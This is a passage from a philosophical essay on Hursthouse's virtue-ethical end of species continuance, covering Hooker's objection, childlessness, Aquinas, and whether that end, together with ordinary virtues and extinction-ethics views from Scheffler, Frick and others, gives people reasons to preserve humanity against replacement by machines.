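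If descent settles membership, the machines that inherit human culture are not members, however much they resemble us, while the distant daughter species belongs to an unbroken line of parents and children. The hard cases then lie in between, such as people born in the ordinary way whose genes engineers had altered a little more in every generation. We could not tell from descent alone when, if ever, they had stopped being human. A naturalist would have to ask whether each change extends the human way of living or begins a different one, as Woodcock asks of the vervet's new alarm call.

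## What the end asks of people who have no children

Hursthouse judges character partly by whether it serves the continuance of the species, which depends on people having children. It may therefore seem that she must find fault with everyone who has none, including nuns and priests, people who cannot conceive, many gay men and lesbians, and couples who do not want children.

Whether a person without children falls short by this end depends on who has to meet the demand. On an individual reading, each person ought to have children, so anyone who has none falls short. On a collective reading, people have to keep the species going together, and some can do their part without having children. Wolves fit the collective reading. In most packs only one pair breeds, while the others, often the pair's older offspring, bring food to the pups and guard them. A young wolf that feeds its siblings for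 a season and dies before finding a mate has helped continue the species in a way characteristic of wolves.

Hursthouse does not draw the distinction in these terms. She came closest in her reply to a critical paper by the philosopher Brad Hooker, both published in the journal Utilitas in 2002.

### Hooker's objection

Hooker is a rule-consequentialist, which means he thinks the right moral rules are the ones that would have the best consequences if people generally accepted them, and that we should judge acts by those rules and not by their individual results. In *The Collapse of Virtue Ethics* (2002), he adds that it makes no ultimate difference whether we talk about rules or virtues. Someone who fully accepts a rule against lying becomes disposed to act, think and react in certain ways, and that disposition is more or less what other people call honesty. So a rule-consequentialist can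 also ask which dispositions would do the most good if people generally had them, and call those the virtues.

Hooker considers Hursthouse's theory the most interesting version of virtue ethics, but argues that its inadequacies suggest revising it toward rule-consequentialism. Her reply addresses the disputed consequences of requiring a virtue to serve the continuance of the human species, or at least not work against it. Under that requirement, homosexuality looks like a vice, since it makes people less likely to have children. Vegetarianism is hard to praise, because the benefit goes to animals. Dying to save an animal or an intelligent alien is even harder to admire, since a human dies and the species gains nothing.

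A rule-consequentialist does not have this trouble with these cases, because he can count the welfare of animals and aliens among the consequences and need not treat the survival of *Homo sapiens* as a separate requirement. He can keep Hursthouse's idea that we recognise virtues partly by the ends they serve, but use a different list of ends.

### Why an orientation is not a vice

Hursthouse replies that homosexuality is not a character trait, so we cannot assess it as a virtue or a vice. Her reply depends on a demanding idea of a trait. As Copp and Sobel explain it, honesty is more than a tendency to say true things. An honest person tells the truth for characteristic reasons, deplores dishonesty in others, and notices when honesty is at issue. A virtue shapes what a person treats as a reason, which sexual orientation does not do. Two gay men may differ in character as much as any other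 two men. One may be faithful and generous and the other neither, and the virtue criterion applies to their fidelity and generosity.

A critic could still object that sexual attraction is open to ethical evaluation, because it is a desire and Hursthouse evaluates people's emotions and desires as well as their traits. But she limits ethical evaluation to what reason and choice can in principle shape. People can learn to control how they act on a desire and whom they hurt by it, but there is little reason to think they can reason themselves into a different orientation. Orientation should therefore fall outside ethical evaluation for much the same reason that a bad knee does. This argument extends her published reply, but it uses only ideas from her book.

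The argument Hursthouse was answering also has a gap, because a person's orientation does not settle whether they help to continue the species. Gay people bring up children, by adoption or otherwise, and they teach and nurse other people's. A settled indifference to whether the next generation has schools or clean water is much closer to a character trait than orientation is. Parents can have it as well as people without children, and it does seem to work against the second end.

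Some philosophers who start from human nature condemn homosexual acts for reasons other than their effect on the birth rate. Finnis (1998), in *The Good of Marriage and the Morality of Sexual Relations*, follows Thomas Aquinas in arguing that such acts violate the good of marriage, which he considers a basic human good. Marriage is not one of Hursthouse's four ends. Anyone who wanted to reach Finnis's conclusion from those ends would have to show, as an empirical matter, that same-sex relationships make people unhappy or damage the groups they live in.

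### Compassion for animals and courage for strangers

Hursthouse also regards vegetarianism as a practice rather than a character trait. One person gives up meat on a doctor's advice, another because she dislikes the taste, and a third because she cannot forget her visit to a slaughterhouse. We learn something about their characters only when we know why they did it. Hursthouse thinks the virtue of compassion may well require the practice.

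In *Environmental Virtue Ethics*, Hursthouse remarks that people usually become vegetarians for moral reasons and not for their health, and that a few have come to see their earlier enjoyment of meat as greedy and self-indulgent. Hursthouse (2006) explains why she does not begin by asking what moral status an animal has. When she worked on abortion, she noticed that other philosophers asked about the moral status of the fetus because they were going to apply a rule about rights or interests to it. A virtue ethicist who asks whether an act is cruel or callous doesn't need to settle the moral status of the fetus or the animal first.

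Hooker admits that people with other food do not need meat for the species to survive, so the second end, continuance of the species, is not really an obstacle to giving up meat. He objects that the moral reason not to eat meat concerns the welfare of the animals, not any benefit to us, however indirect, and he doubts that Hursthouse's theory can do justice to this. He also supposes that people characteristically enjoy eating meat, in which case her third end, which includes characteristic enjoyment, would count against giving it up. She could answer that only the enjoyments we can rightly endorse matter. Hooker thinks that this removes nearly all the descriptive content from "characteristic", and he would drop the reference to characteristic enjoyments.

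Part of this complaint confuses a person's reason for acting with the test of whether her trait is a virtue. The woman who visited the slaughterhouse stopped eating meat because of what happens to the animals, much as someone keeps a promise because she made it. We use the four ends to judge whether her compassion is a virtue, and it passes easily, since people unmoved by suffering would make bad parents and neighbours.

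Hooker could still ask why compassion has to extend to animals. If people who were tender with one another but felt nothing for pigs served the four ends just as well as we do, the criterion would give us no ground for preferring our compassion to theirs. Hursthouse could reply that nobody can train sympathy so selectively, and that people who learn to ignore one kind of suffering get better at ignoring others. That may be true, but the case against cruelty to pigs would then depend on a fact about human psychology, which is roughly what Hooker found unsatisfactory.

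Hursthouse treats self-sacrifice the same way. She holds that courage may require someone to give up their life for an animal or an alien. Suppose a stable is on fire and a groom goes back in for the horses. If he dies, his death does nothing for the continuance of humanity. But the criterion applies to courage as a trait, and courage serves the four ends well, because brave people protect children, face illness and stand up to bullies. A groom who was brave only when humans were in danger would have a different trait, and probably a less reliable one. So a trait can pass the test even though some of the acts it leads to do not serve the ends. Likewise, a trait that leads someone to a childless life may still be a virtue.

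### Continuance is not a foundational value

Hursthouse also gives a more general reply. She follows the philosopher John McDowell in rejecting foundationalism, the view that our ethical beliefs need a basis that we can establish independently of them, so the clause about the species does not specify a foundational value. She cites with approval Gary Watson's description of an ethics of virtue as "a set of abstract theses about how certain concepts are best fitted together".

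On the value reading, everyone able to have children would have some reason to have them, but this follows only if there is a foundational value. Settegast reads Hursthouse as holding that we are already more certain that promises and other people's troubles give us reasons than we could be of any ultimate justification for them. The ends help to explain why these are good reasons. He also rejects Christopher Gowans's criticism, which assumes that we can apply the four ends directly to moral beliefs to get answers. Hursthouse never meant them to replace ethical thought with what Settegast calls a "quasi-technical decision procedure".

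This is a good answer to anyone who tries to deduce a duty to have children from the second end, but it is less clear that it distinguishes her theory from Hooker's. A rule-consequentialist can reject foundations too, and in *Ideal Code, Real World* (2000) Hooker defends his theory largely by how well it matches the moral convictions we already have. A point Hursthouse makes in her notes separates the two theories more sharply.

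### Whose survival and whose enjoyment

Hursthouse explains that only the first and third of the four ends relate to the individual who has the trait. These are that person's own survival, and their own enjoyment and freedom from pain. The second and fourth, the continuance of the species and the good functioning of the group, go beyond any one person. Hursthouse introduced the scheme on page 199 of *On Virtue Ethics* but made this distinction explicit only on page 248, having relied until then on the context and her examples. When she reread those pages, she was embarrassed to find how understandable Hooker's mistake had been.

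The mistake was presumably to read all four ends as benefits to people in general. On that reading, a virtue is a trait that does people good overall, which is close to rule-consequentialism. Hursthouse's test is stricter, because the trait must also be good for the person who has it.

Hursthouse would have a reason to reject a disposition to have as many children as one's body will allow, because it is bad for the woman's own survival and enjoyment. If a much larger population contained enough extra happiness to outweigh the mothers' exhaustion and early deaths, someone who simply added up well-being would have a reason to encourage the disposition. Hursthouse's reason to reject it would remain, so the second end cannot require people to wear themselves out for the species.

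Hooker is not committed to simple addition, or to telling people to maximise the good in everything they do. He says the most familiar form of rule-consequentialism assesses dispositions from an impartially benevolent point of view, but that no true rule-consequentialist could hold that impartial benevolence should be everyone's overriding disposition. His theory does have difficulties about virtue, however. Miller (2013), in *Hooker on Rule-Consequentialism and Virtue*, examines a proposal in Hooker's book that the virtues have intrinsic value and are identical with the dispositions involved in accepting the best rules. Miller isn't sure that Hooker meant to endorse this proposal, and argues that endorsing it would stop his theory from being consequentialist.

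### Eating and having children

Hursthouse's division of the ends resembles one that Aquinas made in the thirteenth century. Aquinas was a celibate friar who believed that natural law contains a precept to preserve the species. In the *Summa Theologiae* (II-II, question 152), he sets out an objection to virginity. According to this objection, God told human beings both to eat and to increase and multiply. Someone who refused all food would sin against the good of the individual, so someone who abstains entirely from procreation must sin against the good of the species (*contra bonum speciei* in the Latin text at Aquinas.cc).

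Aquinas answers that there are two kinds of duty. The duty to eat binds every individual, since no one can stay alive without eating. The duty to procreate falls on "the whole multitude" (in the English text at the Christian Classics Ethereal Library), which has many needs that no one person can meet. The multitude also needs to advance spiritually, so it is enough if some people have children while others devote themselves to contemplation. He compares this to an army, in which some keep watch, some carry the standards and some fight.

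*Of God and His Creatures*, an English version of Aquinas's *Summa contra Gentiles*, contains a shorter form of the same argument. Aquinas argues that the species needs procreation but the individual does not, so some people may abstain from it and become soldiers or contemplatives. He also considers the objection that God gave people reproductive organs and the appetite to use them. He replies that providence gives human beings what the species as a whole needs, without calling on each person to use every endowment. The Catholic Treasury Network, summarising a related question about marriage, says that people observe the natural law if enough of them marry to maintain the race.

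Aquinas's distinction between what each person must do and what only some people need to do fits Hursthouse's ends well, though she does not cite him for it. Nobody can eat or enjoy music on my behalf, but somebody else can bring up the next generation while I do something useful. She cannot borrow his whole argument, because he excuses celibates for the sake of contemplation, and she rejects both contemplation and the good of an immortal soul as ends. She would have to say that people without children can serve the four ends in other ways, as teachers, doctors or good neighbours, or that nothing in their characters works against those ends.

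Finnis insists that Aquinas's moral arguments always go from what is reasonable to what is natural, never the reverse. On that view, the fact that most people can have children and want them does not by itself show that a particular person ought to. Hursthouse reaches a similar position when she describes the characteristic human way of living as a rational way.

### Childlessness as a lack and as a choice

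Foot discusses childlessness in *Natural Goodness* (p. 42), in a passage that Hooker also refers to. She grants that the inability to reproduce is a defect in human beings, as it is in other living things. But she denies that choosing to be childless, or even celibate, is therefore a defective choice, because human good is not the same as the good of plants and animals. People may have work that gives them reason to renounce family life. Having children also matters to us for reasons that don't apply to plants and animals, such as parents' ambitions for their children and the special role of grandparents.

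Hursthouse describes infertility in similar terms. In a passage the philosopher Christine Overall quotes in The MIT Press Reader's *Why Choosing to Have Children Is an Ethical Issue*, she calls being unable to have children "a lack, a privation, a misfortune". Someone who wanted children and could not have them has lost something, as a person does by going blind. This is not a moral criticism, because infertility cannot make anyone an ethically worse human being.

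Overall objects to a further assumption she finds in the passage, that having children is the normal course and only the decision not to have them needs explaining. She thinks the decision to have a child requires more careful justification than the decision not to, because having a child brings a new and vulnerable human being into the world.

Overall is right that the choice to become a parent needs reasons, and the virtue criterion doesn't support assuming otherwise. Some people have children out of vanity or to rescue a failing marriage, and adding to the species doesn't make these good motives. A compassionate person would ask whether she could look after the child. But Overall's point doesn't put childlessness beyond criticism. People can avoid parenthood out of selfishness or a belief that coming into existence is always a harm, and Hursthouse would want to know which traits lay behind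 the decision before judging it.

Hursthouse also does not expect good people to be closely alike. According to Walker (2001), in *Review of On Virtue Ethics by Rosalind Hursthouse*, she allows that having some virtues to a high degree inevitably means having others to a lesser degree, and that one virtue can take up much more of a life than the rest. Walker finds this hard to reconcile with Hursthouse's claim that the virtues form a limited unity. Still, Hursthouse's view leaves room for a good life spent working on hospital wards or in a laboratory, with no time for a family.

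### How many people can be childless

The collective reading depends on enough other people having children. None of these authors works out how many. Where few children die, a population holds steady if women have about 2.1 children each on average. This is slightly more than two because women bear a few more boys than girls and some girls die before they grow up. If a share *c* of women have no children, the rest need to have an average of 2.1/(1−*c*) children each.

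| Share of women without children | Average needed among the others |
|---|---|
| None | 2.1 |
| 10% | 2.3 |
| 20% | 2.6 |
| 50% | 4.2 |
| 80% | 10.5 |

If a fifth of women have no children, the others need to average only half a child more to maintain the population than if all women had children. Some large families and many ordinary ones would make up the difference. If half of women have no children, mothers need to average four. If four fifths have none, mothers would need to average more than ten, which would damage their health and leave them little time for anything else. The ends of individual survival and enjoyment would then count heavily against the arrangement, so a society could not rightly rely on it even if it maintained the population.

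The continuance of the species also does not require a steady population. If women everywhere had 1.6 children on average, each generation would be about three quarters the size of the one before. Eight billion people would become roughly 900 million after eight generations, which would take more than two centuries. The species would not be in danger during that time, though it could not shrink at that rate forever. Someone who decides against children today does not put humanity's survival at risk, and they need not claim that their work makes up for not having them.

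Hooker's theory and Hursthouse's reach nearly the same conclusion about childlessness. A way of life can be acceptable even if it would be disastrous for everyone to adopt it. There is nothing wrong with being a dentist, though people would starve if everyone were one, so the fact that humanity would die out if everyone were celibate does not show that celibacy is wrong. A sensible rule would let people remain childless as long as enough others had children, and a sensible virtue ethicist would say much the same about the choices of people with good characters.

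### The last few hundred

Suppose that a disease leaves three hundred people alive, sixty of them women young enough to have children. If forty-five of the sixty decide not to, the other fifteen would each need to have more than eight children to keep the population level, even if nearly every child survived, which is unlikely without hospitals. One person's decision makes no detectable difference in a population of billions, but in this group each refusal puts a noticeable burden on a few particular people, whom the person refusing probably knows.

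Hursthouse notes that she and Hooker agree that there could be a duty to procreate in certain circumstances. They would presumably give different reasons for it. A rule-consequentialist might say that the best rules contain an exception for emergencies. Hursthouse would more naturally appeal to the virtues, for instance to the injustice of leaving fifteen women to carry a burden that sixty could share. The second end is the same in an emergency as in ordinary times, but each person's share in it is larger, so people can no longer leave it to others.

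Even then the duty would have limits, if the four ends work jointly. It could not bind people who are unable to have children, and they might help most by looking after other people's. A woman who would probably die from pregnancy would have to weigh her own survival against the duty. Nobody could enforce it by rape or forced pregnancy, because these are grave injustices and a group that practised them would be functioning badly by Hursthouse's own definition. If the survivors had good reason to think that any child would starve within a few years, compassion would count against having one, and it is hard to see how having one would continue the species. This leaves open whether a survivor should have a child for the sake of the species, or only for the sake of the child and the people around her.

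There is no exact population size, between billions and the last three hundred people, at which continuing the species changes from a shared task into each person's own. If the population shrank slowly, each person might have good reasons for having one child or none, and the species might still be dying out. On the individual reading we would have to blame most of them, whereas on the collective reading we could look first at how they live together. If people want children but do not have them because housing is too expensive or work leaves no time for a family, their society is failing by the fourth end as well as the second, and we should not criticise childless couples for it.

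## Whether the end gives a person reasons to preserve humanity

A woman among the last three hundred people might have a child because she wants one, because it would be unfair to leave the work to fifteen others, or because she does not want humanity to end. We can understand the first two reasons without any theory about species. Hursthouse uses the continuance of the species to judge people's characters, but it is less clear whether it can also be a person's reason for acting. If it is a reason for everybody, then everybody has a reason to preserve humanity against replacement. If not, any reason to preserve humanity must have another source.

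### From evaluating people to giving them reasons

A short argument seems to lead from Hursthouse's scheme to a reason for everyone:

1. We evaluate human beings by four ends, one of which is the continuance of the species.
2. A being has reason to promote whatever we evaluate it by.
3. So every human being has reason to promote the continuance of the human species.

Hursthouse does not argue that everyone has a reason to preserve humanity because the continuance of the species is an end, though she is easily read that way. That conclusion would also give everyone a reason to oppose even a peaceful replacement of humanity by artificial heirs, if those heirs would not continue the human species.

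We do roughly evaluate human beings by the four ends. But in ethics we evaluate a person's character and the reasons she acts on, according to whether these serve the four ends together. So the argument could show at most that each of us has reason to promote the four ends jointly. That would still matter if replacing humanity harmed neither anyone's survival or enjoyment nor the life of the group, because only the continuance of the species would then be at stake.

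The problem is the principle that a being has reason to promote whatever we evaluate it by. We evaluate a wolf partly by what it contributes to the continuance of wolves, but a wolf has no reasons, since it acts from inclination. It also isn't always good for something to meet the standard for its kind. As Hlobil and Nieswandt report in *Foot without Achilles’ Heel*, critics of Foot point out that we can call a batch of land mines defective and add that this is how they should be.

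The principle fails even when it is restricted to rational beings. We judge a witness's evidence by whether it helps the court reach the right verdict, but a good witness does not try to bring that verdict about. He says what he saw and leaves the verdict to the jury. If he is sure that the defendant is guilty and leaves out a detail that might confuse the jurors, he is a worse witness for it, even if he is right.

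### Standard and aim

A standard is what we judge something by, and an aim is what an agent tries to bring about. For an archer they are the same, because we judge her by whether she hits the target, which is also what she is trying to do. For the witness they differ, and he would do his job badly if he made the standard his aim.

Since the two sometimes coincide, the distinction leaves open whether anyone should aim at the continuance of the species. But the short argument still needs a reason to think that the continuance of the species is like the archer's target and not like the verdict.

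Hursthouse's account of how good people think suggests that it is more like the verdict. According to Settegast, she holds that each virtue has its own characteristic reasons (pp. 121–131). A just person acts on thoughts such as "I promised her" or "It belongs to him", a compassionate person on "You need this more than I do", and a grateful person on "Without her, I would not have been able to do it". A temperate person at a party may decline a drink because he still has to drive.

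None of these thoughts is about the species. Hursthouse also explains why they are good reasons. For honesty (p. 168), she says that lies destroy trust, which real friendship requires, that other people usually find liars out, that someone who sticks to the truth need not monitor her words, and that science depends on a love of truth. She thinks acting on the reasons of the virtues is the most reliable way for a human being to flourish, though it doesn't guarantee flourishing. She uses the four ends at a still more general level, to say what flourishing consists in.

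Hursthouse says repeatedly (pp. 170, 180 and 194) that the ends are not meant to supply motivating reasons, which is consistent with her denial that the continuance of the species is a foundational value. A man who kept his promises in order to preserve humanity would lack something that belongs to justice, because he would not be thinking of the people he made them to. If he came to believe that breaking a promise would do slightly more for humanity, he would have no reason to keep it.

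Hlobil and Nieswandt make the same distinction more formally on Foot's behalf. Suppose somebody helped me get a job, and that this is a conclusive reason to thank her. Then I need no further reason to thank her. I can still ask why her help is a reason for thanks, and Foot answers by describing what human beings need to live well together. But her answer is a reason to believe that the help is a reason for thanks, not an additional reason to thank the person who helped. A grateful person needs no theory of gratitude, just as someone can draw a valid inference in mathematics without being able to prove that it is valid.

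A person can accept Foot's explanation of why promises bind us and still keep a promise simply because she made it. Someone might object that if she knows a promise is a reason because human societies cannot get on without promises, then perhaps she is really acting for the sake of human society when she keeps one. Hlobil and Nieswandt reply that we cannot swap one description of a reason for another, even when the two necessarily go together. That H₂O is water is a reason to believe that the water in my glass is H₂O, but that water is water is no reason to believe it, even though water is necessarily H₂O.

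The reply is compatible with a person caring about the species. Hlobil and Nieswandt say that Foot can remain agnostic about whether facts about the human way of life are ever reasons for someone to act. The woman among the last three hundred may therefore have a child so that humanity will continue, and nothing in the theory makes this a bad reason. But the fact that we judge people partly by the continuance of the species does not by itself give her that reason.

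### Repairing the ship

The four ends do have a place in practical thought when we ask whether the things we treat as reasons really are reasons, though we rarely ask this in daily life. Hursthouse imagines an immoralist who thinks that a practised liar can fool most people most of the time, and that true friendship is a myth because people seek only their own good (pp. 179 and 188). Settegast adds that our ancestors were sure of many beliefs about human life that we now recognise as racist or sexist, so some of ours could be wrong too.

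We cannot check our beliefs about how to live from a neutral position, because any argument for them draws on other such beliefs. This looks circular, so Hursthouse uses the image of Neurath's ship, whose sailors cannot dock and rebuild it from the keel but might replace every plank over a long voyage. Suppose people in a village believe a husband may beat his wife. They can come to reject this without a discovery in biology, because it conflicts with what they already think about cruelty, love and being afraid in one's own home.

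Hursthouse offers the four ends as guidance on which planks are rotten, since the image alone gives none. To judge whether some consideration is a good reason, we ask whether people who acted on it could realise all four ends together. Suppose someone proposes that, from now on, when better beings are ready to take humanity's place, we should treat that as a reason to let humanity end. He would have to show that a character shaped by this reason could serve the four ends, and the continuance of the species would count heavily against him. This is an inference from her method, but it shows how the end can bear on replacement without being anybody's motive, by helping to determine what we should count as a reason.

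But he could answer that the four ends are planks too. If the sailors may replace any plank, they may drop the continuance of the species and keep the other three ends. Anyone who denies this has to explain why that plank is exempt.

### The wolf that asks why

McDowell, whose rejection of foundations Hursthouse shares, gave this worry its best-known form in *Two Sorts of Naturalism* (1995). He imagines a wolf that acquires reason. The wolf may understand that wolves need to hunt in packs, but it can now think of alternatives to what comes naturally, such as idling through the hunt and still taking a share of the prey. When it asks why it should do its part, the answer that wolves hunt together does not settle the matter, because it is asking whether to do what wolves do.

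As Settegast explains the objection, other animals pursue their ends by natural necessity. A wolf grows into the wolf's way of life unless something interferes, but a rational animal is under no such necessity. McDowell writes, in a passage that Hlobil and Nieswandt quote, that reason "enables and even obliges us to step back" from our nature and ask how it bears on what to do.

It is harder to show that the continuance of the species gives an individual reasons to act than to show this for the other ends. A wolf that could reason would have an obvious interest in its own survival and enjoyment, and it would depend on the pack for food. But none of its own needs would give it a reason to care whether there are wolves in a thousand years.

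Copp and Sobel turn the worry into a dilemma for Hursthouse. She says that nature cannot determine how human beings should be, yet she drew up her list of ends by generalising about plants and animals, for which, on her own view, nature does determine this. They consider a trait that would not serve the four ends, such as equal concern for all species. If it follows that we have no good moral reason to adopt the trait, then nature does determine how we should be after all. If it doesn't follow, the four ends have no role in ethics. Copp and Sobel find no new argument in her book for applying the ends to human beings.

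Copp and Sobel also imagine a non-human creature that is as rational and nice as we are, and whose exploitation would make human life go better. They think Hursthouse would have to say that we were morally defective if we failed to exploit it fully. Here they treat the ends as aims. Hursthouse would instead ask whether a readiness to exploit decent and rational creatures is a good trait in a human being, and people who had it would probably be dangerous to one another. But the distinction between standard and aim doesn't explain why the human species should set the standard, which is the question Copp and Sobel press hardest.

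In a passage Settegast quotes, Christoph Halbig objects that it is "simply not the case, neither descriptively nor normatively," that human beings must intend the four ends. Some people care nothing for what happens after they die, and Halbig does not think they have to care. According to Settegast, McDowell holds that natural ends have authority over us only if we freely accept it. On that view, a community that no longer accepted this authority would do nothing wrong by the standard of those ends if it let humanity die out.

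### Replies on behalf of the four ends

The philosopher Julia Annas has suggested that, for Hursthouse, the ends work as a biological barrier. Practical reason has to make a life out of human nature, as a carpenter has to work with the grain of the wood, which explains why some ways of living fail however sincerely people choose them. But Annas sees that a limit on what we can do does not give us a reason to do anything. The continuance of the species is hardly even a limit, because people already have reliable contraception and nothing in their biology would stop a whole population from choosing to die out.

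Micah Lott raises the challenge in order to answer it. He asks why our nature, which evolution produced, should have authority over us once we ask for reasons, as if that authority came to reason "from 'outside'". Defenders such as Lott question whether reason stands outside human nature at all. When we ask how to live well, we are asking how creatures like us can live well, and we have no way of asking that is independent of our species. This is a good reply to someone who imagines stepping out of human life altogether, but it doesn't show that reasoning as human beings commits us to every end on Hursthouse's list. A person can deliberate in a wholly human way, out of love for her friends and fear of pain, and still wonder why there should be human beings in the thirtieth century.

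Settegast's own answer is the most ambitious. He thinks McDowell's worry and Halbig's both assume that the ends must be objects we intend. On his reading, the ends are more like the certainties that Wittgenstein, in *On Certainty*, compared to the hinges on which a door turns. A chemist testing a liquid takes for granted that her flask existed yesterday. She hasn't proved that it did, but her doubts about the liquid make sense only because she doesn't question it. Settegast thinks the four ends play this role in ethics. They form the background against which it makes sense to ask whether somebody ought to keep a promise or help a stranger, so we rely on them whenever we argue about what to do, though we hardly ever mention them. Their authority then comes from the form of practical reason, not from biology. He also points out that Hursthouse claims to find traces of the four ends in rival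 ethical theories (pp. 208–211), as we would expect if all ethical argument depends on them.

On this view, people can revise their ethical beliefs one at a time, as the crew of Neurath's ship replaces planks at sea, but they cannot give up the continuance of the species as an end, because they would then have no standard for judging which beliefs are sound. The view also answers Halbig, since other ethical judgments depend on this end, as on a hinge, whether or not anybody intends it.

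The comparison is much more convincing for some of the ends than for others. We could make little sense of an ethics in which it never mattered whether people lived or died, or were in pain. But the Shakers, a Christian sect that required celibacy, had an ethics that anybody can understand. They argued about honesty and fair dealing as other people do, and kept up their numbers by taking in converts and orphans. A defender could fairly reply that the Shakers relied on other people to have children, so the background was still in place. But this means only that ethical thought in general goes on among people who mostly do raise children. It does not follow that an individual who hopes for a successor to humanity makes no sense. Settegast also describes his aims as "exegetical rather than critical", and an account of what Hursthouse meant does not have to show that she was right.

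Hlobil and Nieswandt also defend Foot, but in a different way. They argue that the demand to step back is confused. If the wolf, or the person, wants a further reason for acting each time it steps back, no standard could ever satisfy it. If it wants a reason to believe that certain considerations really are reasons, a theory of human life can provide one without having to move anybody to act. This answers the person who says she knows she has a reason to keep her promise but asks why she should care. But they concede a stalemate with an opponent who thinks that practical reason has its own standard, independent of the human way of life. They also defend Foot's framework in general, so their argument gives no special support to the continuance of the species as one of the ends Hursthouse lists.

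The authority objection therefore remains serious for the continuance of the species, even if the replies answer it for survival and enjoyment. A person who rejects Hursthouse's naturalism still has her reasons of justice and love, if those are more certain than any theory about them. So it makes sense to ask how far those ordinary reasons support preserving humanity without appeal to the end itself.

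### Ordinary virtues and a distant future

Hursthouse does not apply the virtues to humanity's survival in her published argument, so what follows is a reconstruction. She does apply them to nature in her essay on environmental ethics, which starts from what she calls "the green belief", that we urgently need a fairly radical change in how we engage with the natural world. One way to defend this belief, she suggests, is to reinterpret familiar virtues and vices for a new subject. People have long disapproved of greed, for instance, but they have only recently had to ask whether flying abroad every month is greedy.

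Parental love is the most obvious of the familiar dispositions that bear on humanity's future. Parents want their children to grow up safe, and usually to have the chance of a family of their own. Justice matters because people who come after us will suffer from what we do now, and gratitude because we live on what earlier people built and learned. The temperate thought that if we finish everything tonight there will be nothing left for tomorrow applies to a society as well as to a household.

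Suppose a country votes on whether to lift its limits on machines that can repair and copy themselves and run farms, factories and public offices without human help. Supporters expect incomes to rise by half within twenty years. The government's advisers think there is a two per cent chance that people will lose control of the machines within the next two centuries, and that the machines will then kill everyone and keep running. One voter, Ana, has a twelve-year-old daughter and has never read any philosophy.

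Ana thinks of her daughter first. The girl may live another seventy years, and if the danger is spread evenly over two centuries, about 0.7 of the two percentage points fall within her lifetime. The policy therefore has roughly a one in 140 chance of killing her. Few parents would accept an operation with that risk to make a healthy child richer. Ana's love also makes her care about what happens after her daughter's lifetime, since she hopes for grandchildren and knows her daughter will love them. But she cannot love the people of the year 2200 in the same way, because she doesn't know who they will be.

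Justice applies to more people than love does. If the machines kill people in 150 years' time, their victims will be real people with a right not to be killed, even though Ana will never meet them. The policy also endangers foreigners and children, who have no vote. So considerations of justice apply to the whole two per cent.

Gratitude also gives us a reason for caution, but a weaker one. Fanciullo (2024), in *Why prevent human extinction?*, describes an argument by Patrick Kaczmarek and Simon Beard that gives gratitude more weight than most people would. They hold that many people in the past made grave sacrifices for future generations, and that we would wrong them if we let humanity end, because their sacrifices are worthwhile only if later people exist and have lives worth living. Ana may well feel something like this about the nurses who tested vaccines on themselves. But most people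 sacrificed for their own children or their country, who have already benefited. Gratitude to them gives us a reason to look after what they left us, but it is hard to see how it could require us to preserve it for ever.

Compassion could give a kind person a strong reason to vote yes if half the country is hungry, or if the machines would find treatments for diseases that kill thousands of people a year. Hursthouse's theory has no formula for weighing such reasons against the reasons to vote no. Still, if most of the gains would go to people who are already comfortable, it is hard to see how someone with a daughter like Ana's and a decent regard for strangers could vote yes. By voting no, she would help preserve humanity without thinking about the species. We would expect this on Settegast's reading, which holds that acting for good reasons tends to serve the ends whether or not we have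 them in mind.

In a revised version of the proposal, nobody loses control of anything. The state pays a generous pension to everyone who has no children, but anyone who wants children may have them. It expects the last human being to die contentedly in about five hundred years, with machines to nurse her and take over afterwards. Everyone who lives during that time has a good life.

Ana has few reasons left here. Her daughter will be safe and may have a family. Nobody dies early, so there is no victim for whom Ana could demand justice. People who never exist can't complain that she has treated them unfairly. Finneron-Burns (2017), in *What's wrong with human extinction?*, reaches a similar result from contractualism, the theory that right and wrong depend on principles people could justify to one another. She lists four things that might make extinction wrong: it would prevent millions of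 people from being born, end rational life and civilisation, cause existing people pain or death, and bring psychological traumas. She argues that a contractualist can admit only the last two. If the last generations of the pensioned country really are content, neither applies.

Parental love might do a little more than this, because each generation that has children feels it anew. Handfield, writing on how our species should end, argues that the most important reasons for prolonging it are partial ones, arising from the attachments and projects of the final few generations. He also thinks that impartial reasons will eventually favour hastening our extinction, so our descendants may face a tragic conflict. If he is right about the partial reasons, Ana does not need to love the people of the distant future, because somebody nearer to them will. As long as parents want their children to have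 the chance of a family, each generation has its own reason to continue the species. But a population that gradually lost this wish would also lose the reason, and Ana has no obvious ground for telling them to recover the wish.

### Valuing humanity itself

Some philosophers think the survival of humanity can be a reason in its own right. Mogensen, in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, asks what is so terrible about extinction beyond the deaths of billions of people, since billions will die anyway if humanity survives. The difference is that other people will outlive them. Some philosophers think this matters because many flourishing lives could still come, and others because it is important to conserve something valuable that already exists.

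Samuel Scheffler begins with our attachments. In his doomsday scenario, a person learns that she will live out a normal life but that the earth, with everyone on it, will be destroyed thirty days after her death. He thinks many of us in her position would lose heart in much of what we do. Someone looking for a cure for cancer, for example, might see little point in continuing. In the passage printed in Boston Review's *Death and the Afterlife*, he concludes that the survival of the human race matters more to us than our own survival, in the sense that we would find it much harder to treat anything else as mattering if humanity were about to disappear.

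If Scheffler is right, Settegast's comparison with hinges looks stronger, since a future for humanity would be part of the background that gives our other reasons their point. But Scheffler's argument starts from our guesses about how we would react, and people might still care about their gardens and friends. It also concerns an imminent disappearance, and an end five centuries away need not reduce Ana's contentment much. A researcher in the last generations might be glad that machines would finish her work.

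Fanciullo reports that in 2018 Scheffler supplemented his attachment-based reasons with "attachment-independent" ones. These derive from the value of humanity and are reasons to try to ensure that human generations continue in conditions that allow people to flourish. This brings him close to Johann Frick, who argued in 2017 that humanity has final value, meaning that it is valuable for its own sake, like a great work of art or a wonder of nature. Frick thinks someone who responds properly to this value will be disposed to ensure humanity's survival. He allows that this disposition can give way if future lives would be very bad, and says our reason is to see that humanity "survives in a flourishing state".

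Frick's reason applies directly to the pensioned country, whether or not Ana has a daughter or anybody suffers. If humanity is valuable for its own sake, everyone who can help to preserve it has a reason to do so, and its extinction would be a loss even if nobody minded. Hursthouse makes no such claim in her list of ends. She uses the continuance of the species to judge some traits better than others, whereas Frick treats the survival of humanity as something to protect.

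Fanciullo objects that views like these run into trouble when humanity's value conflicts with the welfare of future people. He compares extinction with an endless future in which every life is barely not worth living. Defenders of final value will probably say that extinction would be better. If every life were barely worth living, they would prefer survival. Suppose the first future is turned into the second by improving one life at a time. Just before the good lives balance the bad ones, the total welfare is slightly negative. If humanity has any value of its own, that value ought to outweigh the small deficit, making survival better than extinction even though the lives are, on balance, bad. Fanciullo thinks that defenders can avoid this result only by arbitrarily restricting when humanity's value counts.

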